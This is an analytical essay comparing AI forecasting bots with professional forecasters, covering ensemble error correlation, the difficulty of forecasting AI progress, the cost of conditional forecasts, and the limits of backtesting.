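*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the professionals gave the right answer to a yes/no question a 70% probability, a gap of that size would mean the bots gave it 69.8%. The difference is far from significant (p = 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In July 2026, before Metaculus published the spring result, Good Judgment wrote that the professionals had won every quarter "by a large margin".

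A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, equivalent to giving the right answer a 62% probability when the professionals gave it 70%. In the spring results, the best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew larger, then levelled off at about 50 bots.

Overlapping errors explain why extra bots add so little. Suppose all bots are equally accurate and the correlation between any two bots' errors is *ρ*. The expected squared error of their average, as a share of one bot's, is

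$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, the share of error that remains is 85% for four bots, 82% for ten and 80% for 274. Adding 264 equally good bots to the first ten would remove only about 2% of the remaining error. The bots added in the tournament were worse than the first ten, and some were near copies of each other. More than a third of the spring bots were Metaculus's own and shared a prompt. Eleven of those used the same model with different search tools, but an unweighted median gives each of them the same weight as any other bot.

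Organisers should therefore select bots before pooling them, as the Good Judgment Project did with its elite forecasters. Metaculus chose its ten bots using questions that the professionals did not answer, which avoids favouring bots that happened to do well on the questions both groups answered. Selection also requires many settled questions, and AI milestones provide too few.

### Whether AI progress is an exception

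Neither organisation has reported a score for AI questions alone. The Forecasting Research Institute reports scores separately for market questions and data series, and Metaculus reports them by question format. Metaculus's tournaments do cover AI, but its examples include whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk. Skill on such questions may not carry over to forecasting what AI will be able to do. One season would also be too short to measure skill on AI questions. If a fifth of the 99 spring questions had concerned AI, a score on them would have had a margin of error of more than eight points either way, given the spread of scores that season.

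Alexander argued in November 2026 that the bots' success does not extend to AI progress, which the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated every year. His latest example is that in summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Some experts whose views he reports doubt that this needs explaining, since even good forecasters are sometimes surprised.

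Misses in the same direction over several years would be stronger evidence for Alexander's claim than many misses in one year. Forecasters see each year's results before they forecast the next, so a group that updates well should be too low about half the time. Four low years in a row would happen by chance about one time in 16. But forecasts have not been too low as consistently as "every year" suggests. AI Digest's volunteers were too high on some benchmarks in 2025 and too low on others, and Coefficient Giving found no overall bias in a Metaculus tournament on AI. Underestimating progress looks more like a habit of particular groups than a general limit on forecasting AI.

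People also seem able to unlearn the habit. Todd says he had corrected his two main mistakes about trends by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people with good records on AI capabilities earned them largely by taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously. Nardo's example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo. It correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, but most of its political and cultural forecasts failed. On this view, extrapolating trends can predict AI capabilities but works badly in politics, where superforecasters earned their reputation.

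The bots' own progress is a small example of trend extrapolation working. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend in ForecastBench scores and projected that bots would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. About four months before the projected date, the institute reported that bots had likely reached parity.

AI systems could in principle extrapolate such trends better than people do, because they can collect and analyse far more data. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, thinks in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that their main advantage is being able to base almost every part of a forecast on historical base rates and detailed analysis, though unprecedented capabilities have no base rate.

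The bots' knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly, because the field moves fast and their training data end months before anyone uses them. Metaculus cites a benchmark on which models' accuracy on true/false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Letting the models search for news reduced the decline but did not remove it. A bot that relies on old data, a prompt favouring the status quo and a cautious market price could easily predict that AI progress will come later than it does.

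### Thousands of questions about one milestone

Low cost matters most for questions that break a distant milestone into parts. Alexander points out that an AI system can forecast an outcome under every combination of several conditions, which would take people far too long. Ten yes/no conditions have 1,024 combinations. The best prizewinning bots in autumn 2025 cost about $1.40 per question, so forecasting every combination once would cost about $1,400. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel pays its experts about $30 per question, so the same forecasts would cost about $31,000 per expert.

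Organisers could also give each wording of an AGI question to separate runs of the same model. That would show how much the answer depends on the definition, without the differences between respondents that complicate survey comparisons.

It is less clear how good AI systems are at conditional forecasts. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Alexander's essay. Experts he spoke to thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters on such questions, and the Institute was preparing a new test. To study cause and effect, it uses *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. This shows how often outcomes actually occur with and without the change, but skill at predicting a game may not carry over to AI policy.

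Generating more forecasts does not provide the missing feedback on their accuracy. Researchers can test a model on past events, but a current model has often seen the outcomes in its training data. Metaculus cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers told models to pretend not to know the outcomes. A model trained before the last five years would not know what happened in them, but it would be a much weaker forecaster than today's models, so researchers could learn little about today's models from its score.

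Unclear resolution criteria remain a problem too. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament, at least one because of ambiguity, although all were due to settle within months. Alexander suggests asking an AI system to forecast what the questioner meant instead of what the rules literally require. That avoids some loopholes, but it leaves no agreed outcome to score the forecast against.

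Errors that bots share may do more harm on long-range questions than on short-range ones. In Metaculus's spring survey, the ten highest-scoring bot makers who replied all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine used GPT-5.4. Suppose a milestone requires five steps, each with a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones do, and bots built on the same model put each chance at 80%. Multiplying their estimates gives 33% instead of the correct 59%, and averaging the forecasts of a thousand such bots would still give 33%.
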